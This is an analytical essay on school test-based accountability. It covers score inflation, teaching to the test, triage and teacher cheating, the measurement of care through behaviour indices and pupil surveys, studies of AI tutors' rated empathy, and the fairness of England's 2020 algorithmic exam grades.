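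Matching the test to the curriculum doesn't prevent score inflation. Koretz explained in Education Week (2008) that scores can become inflated even when every question covers important material, because teachers under pressure spend less time on other important material that the test leaves out. *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) makes the same argument at greater length. Kentucky was one of the worst cases, even though its test followed the state's standards.

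Jacob tested whether predictable questions explained the extra improvement in Texas by comparing individual questions on the TAAS and NAEP. Differences in the skills and formats on the two tests accounted for the extra improvement among fourth-graders but not among eighth-graders.

### Time taken from other subjects

Schools can also raise scores by teaching more of what the test covers. The gains may then be real, but pupils miss what they would otherwise have learned. In a 2007 survey by the Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, 62 per cent of districts said they had increased the time for English or maths in elementary schools since No Child Left Behind. About 44 per cent said they had cut time from other subjects or activities, such as science, social studies, art, music and break. These were officials' own estimates, but the officials had little reason to exaggerate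 the cuts.

As the multitask model predicts, a school might make large, genuine gains in reading and maths on NAEP while its pupils learn much less history than before. That may be a good trade for a 9-year-old who can barely read, but probably not for her classmates who read well.

Similar shifts happen within a subject. Lorrie Shepard, who worked on the 1991 study, recalled in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology) that when tests covered only simple skills, teachers didn't spend time on higher-order thinking. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that Texas teachers in low-scoring schools prepared pupils for tests more often than teachers elsewhere, so the poorest children may have had the narrowest lessons.

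### Help for pupils near the pass mark

No Child Left Behind judged schools mainly by the percentage of pupils who reached a pass mark called proficiency. If the mark was 60, a school got credit for raising a pupil from 58 to 61 but none for raising another from 20 to 50, although the second pupil had learned far more.

*Below the Bubble* (2005), by the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings, describes how teachers at one Texas elementary school responded. They sorted pupils into those who would pass anyway, those close to the passing mark, whom they called "bubble kids", and those with little hope of passing. The bubble kids got most of the extra help. Some teachers were uneasy about this, but the school's rating depended on the pass rate and their time was limited.

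In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach compared Chicago pupils who took a test after it began to count with similar pupils who had taken it before. They did this for both No Child Left Behind and an earlier city reform. Scores rose noticeably in the middle of the distribution. The lowest-achieving pupils did no better than before, and the evidence for the highest-achieving was mixed.

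The gains of pupils in the middle may well have been genuine, so triage isn't the same problem as score inflation. It is also easier to fix, because a school that gets credit for every pupil's progress has less reason to ignore a child who could move from 20 to 50. In 2005 the federal government began a pilot programme that let states count growth. But a growth measure still relies on the same tests, so it does nothing about coaching.

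### Cheating

Some teachers changed their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's records for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils gave suspiciously similar strings of answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. It became more common when incentives increased, even slightly. In Atlanta, a state investigation in 2011 implicated 178 educators at 44 schools in cheating.

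These cases were serious for the pupils involved, because a child with a false pass may not get the help she needs. But cheating on the scale found in Chicago could not account for most of the inflation in Texas. If cheating raised scores by one standard deviation in 5 per cent of classrooms, the average would rise by 0.05 standard deviations. The excess gain in Texas was 0.18 among white fourth-graders and larger among others.

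### What pupils gained

Accountability also produced gains that score inflation cannot easily explain, because they appeared on NAEP. The best-known estimates come from Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob's *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011). The law applied to every state, so no state could serve as an unaffected comparison. But it changed less in states that already penalised schools for poor results. Dee and Jacob therefore compared the change in NAEP trends in those states with the change in states that had no such system before the law.

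They estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, a large effect comparable to that of small classes in Tennessee. They also found some improvement in eighth-grade maths, particularly among low-achieving groups, but none in reading. The estimates depend on the assumption that, without the law, trends in the two groups of states would have changed in the same way, which nobody can check directly.

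The results from Texas fit this pattern fairly well. Texas clearly outpaced the country on NAEP only in fourth-grade maths, where different groups gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations over four years. TAAS scores rose even faster, so the TAAS gains reflected both real learning and score inflation. Maths may respond more than reading because children learn most of their maths at school, while their reading also depends on words and facts they pick up elsewhere.

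Some older evidence suggests benefits for reading too. In a 1990 study by Linda Winfield of the Educational Testing Service, eighth-graders in schools with minimum competency tests scored higher on NAEP reading than those in schools without them, by 0.29 standard deviations for white students and 0.38 for black students. There was no advantage in fourth grade. The schools may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than Dee and Jacob's. Still, if test-based accountability only inflated scores, the gains sometimes seen on NAEP, a test for which nobody was preparing, would need another explanation.

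### Could lax security or low effort explain the gap?

Richard Phelps, the most persistent critic of the research on score inflation, accepts that scores inflate but blames poor test security. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps starts with John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor who found in 1987 that every state reported its elementary pupils to be above the national average. The finding became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Researchers have often cited it as evidence against high-stakes tests, but Phelps points out that all but one of the tests Cannell studied had no official consequences for pupils, teachers or schools. Districts bought the tests from publishers, ran them themselves, and could reuse the same questions for years and let teachers see them in advance.

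This correction is fair, and it suggests that the hope of good publicity can be enough to inflate scores. Phelps's own statistical evidence for the role of security is much weaker. He measured inflation as a state's margin above the national average on these tests minus its margin on NAEP. Inflation averaged 10.6 percentage points in states with lax security and 8.9 in states with tight security. But when he analysed several factors together across 20 states, security had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.61). Phelps admits that this was a poor test, because some states may have described the security of a different exam.

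In the same analysis, states with high-stakes tests had somewhat less inflation, but the result was only weakly significant (p = 0.085). The inflation was also measured on those states' low-stakes tests, so the result is little evidence of what happens to scores on high-stakes tests. The strongest predictor of inflation was a low NAEP score, which Phelps interprets as a sign that officials in weak states were covering up poor results. However, part of that relationship comes from the method, because Phelps subtracted each state's NAEP margin to calculate its inflation, so a low NAEP score automatically raised the figure.

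The objection about effort is more serious for the 1991 study, since pupils might not bother with a test that researchers hand out for no reward. To check for this, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B a few weeks after the official test, with the same format but different questions and no stakes. The median scores were within a month of the official ones. If low effort explained the poor results on Test C, it should have lowered these scores too. The result also counts against leaked questions and altered answer sheets, which would have raised scores only on the official form. The check isn't conclusive, because the sample was small and unrepresentative, and the extra practice could have offset a loss of effort.

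Phelps replies that if stakes made no difference to effort, the test may have had no real stakes. But the district published its schools' results, so teachers and principals could have felt pressure while 8-year-olds tried about equally hard on both forms. His complaint that the researchers never named the district or the tests is harder to answer, because without those names nobody can repeat the study or compare the two tests' content.

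Low effort could explain the gap with NAEP only if pupils' effort fell over time. Klein and colleagues thought effort should be fairly consistent from year to year, and no change in NAEP's purpose in the 1990s would obviously have made pupils try less.

Phelps also doubts that coaching works well enough to matter. He cites a review of coaching for the SAT, the American university admissions test, that found average benefits of 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in maths. He calls this "virtually nothing". But 0.16 is twice the average gap that Jacob found between state tests and NAEP over two years, and schools can coach pupils for much longer than commercial courses do.

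Phelps's better argument is that there is no reason to expect two separately written tests to agree. Third-grade maths differed from state to state, and a district's curriculum might well have changed between 1986 and 1990. He thinks most parents would be content with any coherent maths curriculum. He may be right, but parents who saw scores recover after 1987 would reasonably have concluded that children were getting better at maths in general. If pupils had mainly exchanged the skills on one test for those on another, the published scores were misleading, even if nobody cheated and every teacher followed the curriculum.

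Poor test security and coaching can both inflate scores at the same school, so one explanation doesn't rule out the other. There is little dispute that score inflation exists. Even Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, an article hostile to Koretz's work, calls it real and common.

### The gap since 2009

Most of these studies describe the 1990s, but *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) extends the comparison to 2024. It compares state and NAEP trends in reading and maths for grades 4 and 8 in all 50 states and Washington, DC. It excludes periods in which a state changed its test or pass marks, since a new test can make scores rise or fall for reasons unrelated to learning. Its main estimates also leave out 2019 to 2022, when the pandemic disrupted schools. This left 628 pairs of two-year trends.

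State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Jacob's figure for the 1990s was 0.08, and an earlier study by Ho found the same average gap in 26 states between 2003 and 2005. The gap is now a little over half that size and far smaller than the one in Kentucky, but it is still large compared with the gains. In the periods since 2015, state scores rose by an average of 0.041 every two years while NAEP scores fell by 0.008, so none of the average improvement that states reported appeared on NAEP. If the gap on an unchanged test grew by 0.05 every two years, it would reach 0.20 after eight years, nearly as much as Dee and Jacob's estimate of the law's benefit to fourth-grade maths.

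The new figures support the older finding that official scores tend to overstate progress, but they are weaker evidence that high stakes are the reason. The paper leaves the cause open, because state tests may also measure real learning of state curricula that NAEP covers less well. Penalties alone do not easily explain the timing either. Federal pressure eased after 2015, yet the average gap was about the same in the later years (0.049) as over the whole period (0.045), and between 2011 and 2013 there was no gap on average. Perhaps publicity and local pressure kept teachers preparing for the tests, as they may have done with the tests Cannell studied, but the data cannot show whether this happened.

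A biased test can still be useful if the size of its bias is roughly known. In this model, NAEP's two-year trends have no systematic bias, but they are noisy because NAEP tests relatively few pupils in each state, while state tests cover nearly all of them. Used alone to estimate the true NAEP trend since 2015, a state's own test trend had a typical error of 0.087 standard deviations, and the observed NAEP trend had a typical error of 0.046. When reardon and colleagues combined the two, correcting for the average gap between them and giving less weight to large changes on the state test, the error fell to 0.022.

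## What is care in teaching, and can it be measured?

An audit test can establish whether a rise in reading scores is real, but even a perfect reading test doesn't measure whether a child's teacher knows her or would notice if she were miserable. Critics of test-based accountability often have this kind of care in mind, and whether anyone can measure it depends on what it is. The most influential account of care in education comes from Nel Noddings, an American philosopher who had taught high school maths.

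### Attention, action and recognition

Noddings was a founder of care ethics, an approach to moral philosophy that developed in the 1980s and starts with relations between people rather than with individuals or rules. In *The caring relation in teaching*, Noddings (2012) accordingly treats care as something that happens between a teacher and a pupil, not as a quality of the teacher.

A caring teacher pays attention to what the pupil is going through. She listens for the needs he expresses as well as those the school assumes he has, such as learning this week's algebra. Her energy then begins to flow towards his needs and aims, which Noddings calls motivational displacement. Often this just means helping him with a problem. If she can't give him what he wants, or thinks he shouldn't have it, she still has to answer in a way that keeps them talking. The pupil also has to show that he has received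 the care, though a nod, another question or more energy in his work can be enough. If he never responds, there is no caring relation, however hard the teacher has tried.

Many conscientious teachers work hard for their pupils but act on their own idea of what the pupils need. Noddings calls them virtue carers. Her essay *Caring in education* describes pupils who say of such a teacher, "She makes us work hard." They accept that she cares but don't feel cared for.

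Making care depend on the pupil's response seems too strict. A withdrawn child may be grateful for a teacher's kindness without showing it, and some people realise only at 30 that a demanding teacher was on their side. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a pupil's response is a teacher's best evidence that her attention and help have reached him, so she should worry if she never sees one.

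Critics of care ethics also accuse it of parochialism and ambiguity, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*. The charge of parochialism seems partly fair in a class of 30, where time a teacher spends on one pupil's troubles is time not spent on the other 29. Noddings accepts that this conflict is real, since many of the others are ready to learn exactly what the curriculum prescribes, but she leaves it to the teacher's judgement.

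### What a count would record

Noddings gives the classroom example of a pupil who hates school, and maths most of all. Two teachers could each have such a pupil in a school that uses software to log teachers' kind phrases and their minutes of contact with each child.

One teacher spends ten minutes taking the boy through fractions, tells him that he can do it and praises his effort four times, but never asks why he hates school. The other says little to him during the lesson, but afterwards she asks what is wrong and learns that a classmate laughed at one of his answers. She stops calling on him without warning and lets him try out his answers on a partner first, and two weeks later he puts his hand up.

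The log records four kind phrases and ten minutes for the first teacher, and no kind phrases and two minutes for the second. It doesn't capture the second teacher's attention, because it doesn't distinguish two minutes of listening from two minutes of talking. It also omits her action, which was mainly to stop doing something, and the boy's recognition, because that was something he did himself two weeks later.

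Trained observers would measure care better than a log, but Noddings objects to any instrument that scores only the teacher's behaviour, because "the students may not agree" that a high-scoring teacher cares. Researchers can avoid this objection by asking pupils directly or by looking at what pupils do afterwards, including whether they turn up, stay out of trouble and finish school.

### Teachers' effects on behaviour and graduation

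The value-added measure is a statistical estimate of how much a teacher or school raised pupils' test scores beyond what was expected from each pupil's earlier scores and background. A teacher whose pupils keep doing better than expected has high value-added. Economists have adapted this measure to study pupils' later behaviour.

Jackson (2019), in *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, applied the method to about 574,000 ninth-graders (aged 14 or 15) in North Carolina between 2005 and 2012. Each teacher had two value-added estimates, one for test scores and one for an index of behaviour made up of absences, suspensions, course grades and on-time promotion to tenth grade. Jackson calculated both from the teacher's effects in other years, so the pupils whose later lives the study examined had not contributed to their own teacher's rating.

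A teacher one standard deviation above average in raising test scores increased her pupils' chance of graduating on time by 0.12 percentage points. A teacher equally far above average in improving behaviour increased it by 1.46 points. If each taught 100 ninth-graders a year, the teacher who improved behaviour would add about three graduates every two years, while the teacher who raised scores would add about one every eight years.

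The teachers who were good at raising test scores were often not the ones who were good at improving behaviour. Nearly 40 per cent of the third of teachers who improved behaviour least were above average at raising scores, compared with only 58 per cent of the third who improved it most. *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (Jackson, 2016), the research paper behind the article, found that test scores and behavioural measures together accounted for more than twice as much of teachers' predictable influence on later outcomes as test scores alone.

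The behaviour index has two weaknesses. Pupils who don't move up to tenth grade on time are unlikely to graduate on time, so part of the index's link with graduation is nearly automatic. Teachers also award the grades, so one who always marks generously would score well on the index every year. But Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov (2021), in *The Effects of Teacher Quality*, linked North Carolina's school records to arrest and court records and found a similar pattern in an outcome that teachers don't award. Teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance also reduced their pupils' chance of a later arrest, while teachers' effects on test scores had no relation to it.

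The North Carolina studies don't isolate care, because a teacher might improve attendance by being kind, by being strict or by teaching interesting lessons. They do show that an important part of what good teachers achieve is missing from their pupils' scores, and care could be one of the ways teachers achieve it.

### What pupils in Chicago reported

Chicago's public schools have surveyed pupils almost every year since 2008, and some of the questions come close to what Noddings means by recognition. Pupils rate their agreement with statements such as "People here notice when I'm good at something." In *School Effects on Socio-emotional Development, School-Based Arrests, and Educational Attainment*, Jackson, Porter and colleagues (2020) combined the answers into an index of social well-being (belonging and getting on with others) and an index of work habits (effort and persistence). They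 calculated how much each high school improved its ninth-graders' answers compared with those of similar pupils at other schools.

The table gives the estimated effects, in percentage points, of attending a school one standard deviation above average in each respect. The figures come from *Linking Social-Emotional Learning to Long-Term Success*, which the same researchers wrote for Education Next.

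| What the school is good at raising | Graduating from high school | Enrolling in a four-year college | Being arrested at or through school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | +1.2 | +2.3 | −0.6 |
| Social well-being | +1.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| Work habits | +1.6 | +3.2 | −0.8 |
| All three | +1.9 | +3.6 | −0.9 |

Only about 4 per cent of pupils were ever arrested in this way, so a fall of 0.9 percentage points is a reduction of about a fifth. Schools that improved social well-being also cut absences by 1.3 days a year, while schools that raised test scores cut them by 0.9 days.

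Families choose schools, so better results might simply reflect more ambitious families. Jackson and colleagues checked this by using the school assigned to each pupil's address, whether or not the pupil went there, and by comparing siblings. The results were similar, although less precise for siblings.

The advantage over test scores is much smaller here than in North Carolina, where it was more than ten to one. This study compares schools using pupils' answers, while the North Carolina study compared teachers using school records, so the ten-to-one ratio may not hold generally.

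On average, care and tested skill went together in Chicago's schools. Schools that improved social well-being raised test scores by 6 per cent of a standard deviation, nearly as much as the 6.8 per cent at schools with a record of raising test scores. A school with unhappy pupils would therefore be wrong to assume that it must give up results to help them. However, The Hechinger Report's *Early research focuses on schools that develop students social emotional qualities* described some schools that were outstanding at improving either well-being or test scores but terrible at the other.

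### Test scores and adult earnings

The strongest evidence in favour of test scores comes from *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013). The study linked the records of about a million pupils in a large American city to federal tax returns to find out whether teachers who raised scores in grades 3 to 8 also changed their pupils' adult lives. Critics had suggested that such teachers might only be good at preparing children for tests.

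One year with a teacher one standard deviation above average raised the chance of attending college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from a base of 37 per cent. In classes of 28, that is about one more college student for every four classes. The year with such a teacher also raised earnings at age 28 by 1.3 per cent and made girls less likely to have a child as teenagers.

More ambitious parents might have secured the better teachers, so Chetty and colleagues also studied staff changes. When a teacher with high value-added leaves a school, the next year's pupils in that grade get a weaker teacher on average, although the families are much the same. College attendance fell for those pupils, by an amount that implied almost the same teacher effect as before (0.86 points). This second method wasn't precise enough to estimate earnings, so the 1.3 per cent figure depends on the statistical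 controls having accounted for differences between families.

A good teacher's effect on test scores faded quickly in later grades, but the benefits reappeared in adulthood. Perhaps good teachers also gave their pupils something that later tests did not measure, such as confidence or better habits, and the pupils' high scores were partly a sign of it. The data cannot show whether this happened. If it did, test scores sometimes serve as a proxy for the same goods that people say they leave out.

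The earnings results are compatible with Jackson's, because test scores can be informative about teachers and still omit a great deal. Chetty and colleagues measured only the part of a teacher's influence on earnings that goes along with higher scores. They point out that a teacher could also raise earnings in other ways, so her full effect may be larger.

The results also come from a time when the district did not judge teachers by value-added. Chetty and colleagues estimated that replacing the bottom 5 per cent of teachers with average ones would be worth about $250,000 per classroom in pupils' lifetime income, or $185,000 if the district had to identify the bottom group from three years of scores. They assumed in both cases that value-added would remain as good a signal once jobs depended on it, but warned that teaching to the test or cheating could weaken it. Score inflation in Kentucky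 and Texas makes that a serious worry.

Higher earnings are also only one reason to value care. A ten-year-old spends about a thousand hours a year at school, and it matters whether she is lonely there, even if it makes no difference to what she later earns. A study of adult outcomes would not measure that loneliness, however long it ran.

### Why surveys make poor targets

Reference bias is the main obstacle to a government ranking schools by pupils' answers, even if those answers predict a lot. It arises when people answer the same question by different standards. For example, two pupils may each do an hour of homework a night, but one has classmates who do two hours and the other has classmates who do none. If asked whether they are hard workers, the first may honestly say no and the second yes.

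Lira, O'Brien and colleagues (2022), in *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures*, found this effect in Mexico. They compared year groups within the same school, using 562 high schools that happened to take part in a national survey of final-year pupils in both 2012 and 2013. Pupils with better grades rated themselves higher in grit, meaning perseverance towards long-term goals (standardised coefficient 0.43), but pupils whose schoolmates had better grades rated themselves lower (−0.25).

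Lira and colleagues helped to explain why in a study of almost 22,000 pupils in one American district. They used timetables to separate schoolmates who shared a class with each pupil from those who did not. Pupils rated themselves lower when their classmates had higher grades, but other schoolmates' grades did not have this effect, as one would expect if pupils compared themselves with people they could see at work. In a third study, of about 1,300 final-year pupils, the bias did not appear in a task that measured self-control directly instead of asking about it.

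A school that teaches children to expect more of themselves could lower its own survey results. Lira and colleagues think this may explain why several evaluations found that charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, raised grades, attendance and college enrolment without changing pupils' ratings of their own self-control.

This problem affects the Chicago results less than it would affect a league table. They are based on how pupils' answers changed, compared with those of similar pupils, and the researchers checked them against arrests and college records. A survey can reveal a pattern across 133 high schools and still rank two particular schools in the wrong order.

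Attaching stakes to the questionnaires would add a second problem. The psychologist Angela Duckworth, who devised the best-known questionnaire on grit, warned in an article carried by KUER (2015) that educators might, even unintentionally, press pupils to misrepresent themselves to make their teacher or school look better. Pupils coached to tick "strongly agree" learn nothing useful, whereas those coached for a maths test at least learn some maths. Duckworth and David Yeager set out these limits in a 2015 essay, arguing, as Education Week (2015) reported, that reference bias alone rules out using questionnaires to compare schools or classrooms for accountability. They also considered other kinds of measure, and wrote in the abstract, reproduced by the American research agency WestEd, that they "do not believe any available measure is suitable for between-school accountability judgments".

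Pressure on teachers could distort school records too. Jackson notes that teachers could improve the behaviour index by inflating grades or not reporting misconduct. One of Jackson's suggestions is to judge a teacher by how her pupils behave the following year, when somebody else keeps the records. That would help if only a few teachers were under pressure, but if the whole school were, next year's teacher would have the same reason to make the records look better.

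### Rating an AI tutor's empathy

AI tutors have given researchers a new way to study care, because everything they do for a pupil is in the text. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 35 people with teaching experience compared human and AI tutors without knowing that any AI was involved. They read 210 pairs of conversations about primary-school maths problems. For each pair, five raters decided which tutor was better at engaging the pupil, showing empathy, guiding them towards the answer without giving it away, and being concise.

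On average, the raters preferred the AI tutor to the human on all four, although its lead in engagement could have been chance. Its largest average lead was in empathy, where 80 per cent of the raters chose the AI more often than the human. Even this lead was modest, averaging 0.65 on a scale from −5 (all five raters chose the human) to +5 (all five chose the AI), so the AI received 13 percentage points more of the votes. The raters also disagreed with one another a good deal.

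The set-up limits what this result can show about care. The pupil in every conversation was a language model playing a child with a particular misunderstanding. The human tutors were paid online workers who knew this, so they had nobody to care for and little reason to be warm. They typed without a spellchecker, and their mistakes may have counted against them. The raters saw only five turns of each conversation and were told to concentrate on the tutor's messages rather than the pupil's. That was sensible for comparing tutors, but it set aside the pupil's response, and Noddings would not call an exchange caring without that response.

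The raters also seem to have been recording a general impression. Each rater's scores for the four qualities agreed more closely than different raters' scores for the same quality. Higher empathy scores also went with more joyful and less angry wording, according to software that classifies the emotion in a text. A tutor could use plenty of cheerful wording, much like the kind phrases in the imagined log, without having understood the pupil.

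Text ratings can establish whether a tutor's messages sound kind and patient to an experienced reader. This matters because a pupil is unlikely to confide in a tutor that sounds bored. The study is good evidence that software need not sound colder than a person. But how warm a tutor sounds depends on how developers build and train it, and one trained only to raise pupils' success may rarely encourage them. The ratings also cannot establish whether a real child would feel noticed. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that firmer conclusions would require a study with real pupils and teachers.

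### Can software care, or free teachers to care?

Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that software might have the advantage over teachers because empathy is tiring. A teacher who meets the same mistake for the hundredth time may just give the answer. A language model doesn't get tired, so they say it can show, or "pretend to show", endless compassion.

On Noddings's account, whether an AI tutor can care for a pupil depends mostly on motivational displacement, that is, on whether the pupil's needs move anything inside the system. We can't tell this from a transcript, even if the tutor responds to what the pupil writes, changes what it does next and gets a warm reply. There is also a practical difference between a teacher and an AI tutor, even for people who think motivation hardly matters if the pupil feels heard and learns his fractions. A teacher who is moved by a pupil's trouble can change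 the seating plan, telephone his mother or forget about fractions for a day. An AI tutor can do only what its developers have provided for, which might include alerting an adult, who would then have to do the caring.

A more modest hope is that AI will give teachers more time to care. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues argue that AI could take over repetitive and exhausting work, so that teachers could concentrate on mentoring and other duties that need social and cultural understanding. This is plausible for some tasks, such as marking routine exercises. However, their study didn't measure teachers' time, and a school under pressure to raise scores could easily use the saved hours for larger classes or more test practice. Many caring relations also begin with help on schoolwork. Noddings recommends asking pupils to think aloud, because a teacher who listens to a child work through a problem learns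 about the child as well as the mistake. If software takes over all those conversations, teachers will know their pupils less well, even if they have more time for them.

The third possibility is that AI displaces teachers' care. Thomas, who argued that the quality of a child's connection with a teacher can't be quantified, objects that companies often pitch AI products as substitutes for people. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, describe a "personhood conferral problem", in which learners begin to treat a tutor as a mentor, confidant or authority because it talks like one. In Noddings's terms, these learners would be recognising care that nobody was giving. Qadir and Mumtaz fear that pupils will become emotionally dependent on such systems and miss the harder relationships through which people grow up.

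There is still little evidence for displacement. Qadir and Mumtaz cite a safety evaluation of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in which users expressed attachment ("This is our last day together"), and a 2023 report by the campaign group Public Citizen that described suicides linked to relationships with chatbots. These are serious reasons for caution, but they concern general chatbots and companions rather than tutors in schools. Qadir and Mumtaz's own data are some 105,000 comments on YouTube videos, about two-thirds of them on debates generated by AI. The comments show how readily people attribute human qualities to AI, but not how many pupils become attached to a tutor, or whether those who do then talk less to their teachers. Researchers have also begun to test models for relationship risks, but these tests examine only the models' replies, not children's friendships. Testing for displacement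 would require a study that followed pupils for a year or more and asked about the adults and friends in their lives as well as the software.

A pupil who becomes attached to an automated tutor might lose nothing by it. If no adult has time for him, he could be better off with a patient tutor than with nobody, and it would then be wrong to compare the tutor with an ideal teacher. But a school that accepted this argument too quickly would have less reason to find an adult for him.

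### Would a care score bring in money?

Supporters of measurement argue that governments and school boards pay for what they can see improving, so a good that nobody measures gets no money. Jackson's data strengthen their case. Teachers' experience, certification, exam scores and choice of college helped to predict their effects on test scores but not on behaviour. A district that looked only at scores and qualifications could not tell which teachers were keeping pupils in school, and might let those teachers go.

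One objection to measuring care is that the score would itself become a target. A school that needed more pupils to agree that "People here notice when I'm good at something" could hand out certificates every Friday. Pupils could then agree truthfully even if nobody had paid attention to them. The incentives would also depend on the funding rule. If money went to schools with high scores, heads would have a reason to coach pupils on their answers, and if it went to schools where pupils felt neglected, heads would have a reason not to improve. Software that claimed to read pupils' feelings from their faces would not solve this problem, and European Union law bans such systems in schools except for medical or safety reasons.

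The argument about money justifies measuring care only if the results carry no rewards or penalties for the people being measured. Chicago's survey was valuable to researchers under roughly those conditions, and Education Next's article limits its claim for such surveys to "a low-stakes environment". A district could survey a sample of pupils, publish the results only for the district as a whole, and use them to argue for a larger budget.

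A school funder could pay for conditions that make care more likely. Noddings suggests smaller classes, more time for teachers and pupils to get to know each other, and keeping a class with the same teacher for about three years instead of one. These are easy to count and budget for. They don't guarantee that any child will feel cared for, but a school that adopted them purely for the money would still have smaller classes and teachers who had known their pupils for longer.

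## How can a proxy make a school's decisions unjust?

Care concerns what one pupil needs, but a school also has to decide between pupils. It has limited tutoring hours and counselling appointments, and its grades affect what pupils can do later. These decisions can be unjust in three ways.

A school's decision may give a pupil less than a fair share of help. The procedure may be unfair, because nobody explains the decision or gives her a way to challenge it. Or the school may fail to respect her as an individual, by judging her on what similar people have done and ignoring what she has done herself. A decision can be fair in one of these ways and unfair in another. A lottery for tutoring places would be an open procedure but could leave out the pupils who most need a tutor. A teacher who chose those pupils privately might share out the help well and still owe the others an explanation.

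### Average gains and the pupils furthest behind

Suppose a learning-based system has ten hours of tutoring to divide between two pupils. Amina scores 70 out of 100 and Ben scores 40. Each hour raises Amina's score by 2 marks and Ben's by 1, perhaps because he first has to catch up on earlier material.

| Rule | Hours for Amina and Ben | Final scores | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tutoring | 0 and 0 | 70 and 40 | 55 | 30 |
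| Largest average gain | 10 and 0 | 90 and 40 | 65 | 50 |
| Equal hours | 5 and 5 | 80 and 45 | 62.5 | 35 |
| Priority to the lower scorer | 0 and 10 | 70 and 50 | 60 | 20 |

A system rewarded for the average gain would give Amina every hour, because an average counts a mark the same whoever earns it. Even equal hours would widen the gap. (A pass rate distorts help differently, by favouring pupils near the pass mark, as it did in Texas.)

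Many people think Ben's marks should count for more because he is further behind, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Prioritarians can still give the hours to Amina if Ben would gain too little from them. If the designers count each of his marks as more than two of Amina's, he gets all ten hours. But if he gained only a tenth of a mark per hour, they would have to count each of his marks as more than twenty of hers, and few people would go that far. Designers can use data on past pupils to help estimate how fast each child will improve, but not to decide how much priority Ben should have. A system that simply maximises the average gives him no priority, because it counts every pupil's marks equally.

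### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020, the UK government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to find another way to award A levels, which pupils take at 18 and universities use for admissions, and GCSEs, which they take at 16. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs in the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) that it had first advised holding socially distanced exams, and that it had considered both this and delaying the exams better options than calculated grades.

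Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have got, and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, explains why it didn't simply use the teachers' grades. They would have raised the share of A* grades at A level from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a year. Some schools had also been more generous than others, so pupils with cautious teachers would have lost out. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings but used statistics to decide how many of each grade a school would get. For each grade, the formula was

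P = c + r(q − p).

P is the predicted share of this year's pupils who get at least that grade, and c is the share of the school's recent pupils who did. The other terms adjust for differences between the two groups. The terms q and p are the shares expected for this year's pupils and the recent pupils, based on national data on how earlier exam results relate to later grades. The term r, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the adjustment when many pupils have no earlier results on record.

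Ofqual's report gives the example of a class of 35. In recent years, 95.5 per cent of the school's pupils had got at least an E, the lowest pass. This year's class had slightly better earlier results, so the prediction rose to 96.9 per cent. That left 3.1 per cent of the class, or about one pupil, to fail. The pupil at the bottom of the teachers' ranking therefore got a U (ungraded), whatever grade the teachers had proposed. A final national adjustment could change the grades of pupils close to a boundary, but this pupil was near the middle of the U range.

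The formula could also hold back the best pupil in a class, because Ofqual used pupils' earlier results only to make predictions for the group. In the report's illustrative table, 36.1 per cent of pupils with the strongest GCSE results got an A*, compared with 0.2 per cent of those in the sixth tenth. If one of the strongest pupils replaced one from the sixth tenth in a class of 30, the expected number of A* grades would rise by only 0.36, which rounds to zero. If nobody at the school had got an A* in recent years, she probably couldn't get one either, even if her teachers ranked her first and were sure she deserved it.

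Ofqual knew about this problem. An MP on the Education Committee said Ofqual had estimated that about 0.2 per cent of pupils were affected. Taylor replied that Ofqual had looked for ways to identify them, but that a valid decision needed human judgement and therefore an appeal. Ofqual also decided not to allow for schools that were improving, because past trends were a poor guide. Only 0.8 per cent of schools and colleges had beaten the average national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016. This decision was reasonable for reducing overall error, but it didn't help pupils at schools that really had improved.

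The rules for small classes created another inequality. Where a school had fewer than five pupils in a subject, Ofqual used the teachers' grades unchanged, and where it had five to 15, Ofqual blended them with the statistics. Teachers' grades were generally generous, so small classes, which were more common in private schools, did better. Taylor accepted this but argued that the process as a whole reduced private schools' advantage, compared with using teachers' grades for everyone.

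Pupils also had little chance to understand or challenge the procedure. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the grading in all four UK nations, found that regulators published the full technical details only on results day. It also found little human review of individual results before then, because the regulators expected appeals to deal with errors. But a pupil in England could not challenge a teacher's judgement just by arguing that she deserved a B rather than a C. She needed grounds such as bias, and Halfon (2020), the committee's chair, had warned in July that bias would be very hard for individual pupils to prove.

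Results came out on 13 August. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) reports that 39 per cent of A-level entries got a lower grade than the teacher had proposed. On 17 August, Ofqual told exam boards to award the higher of the two grades, and 68 per cent of candidates had at least one grade raised.

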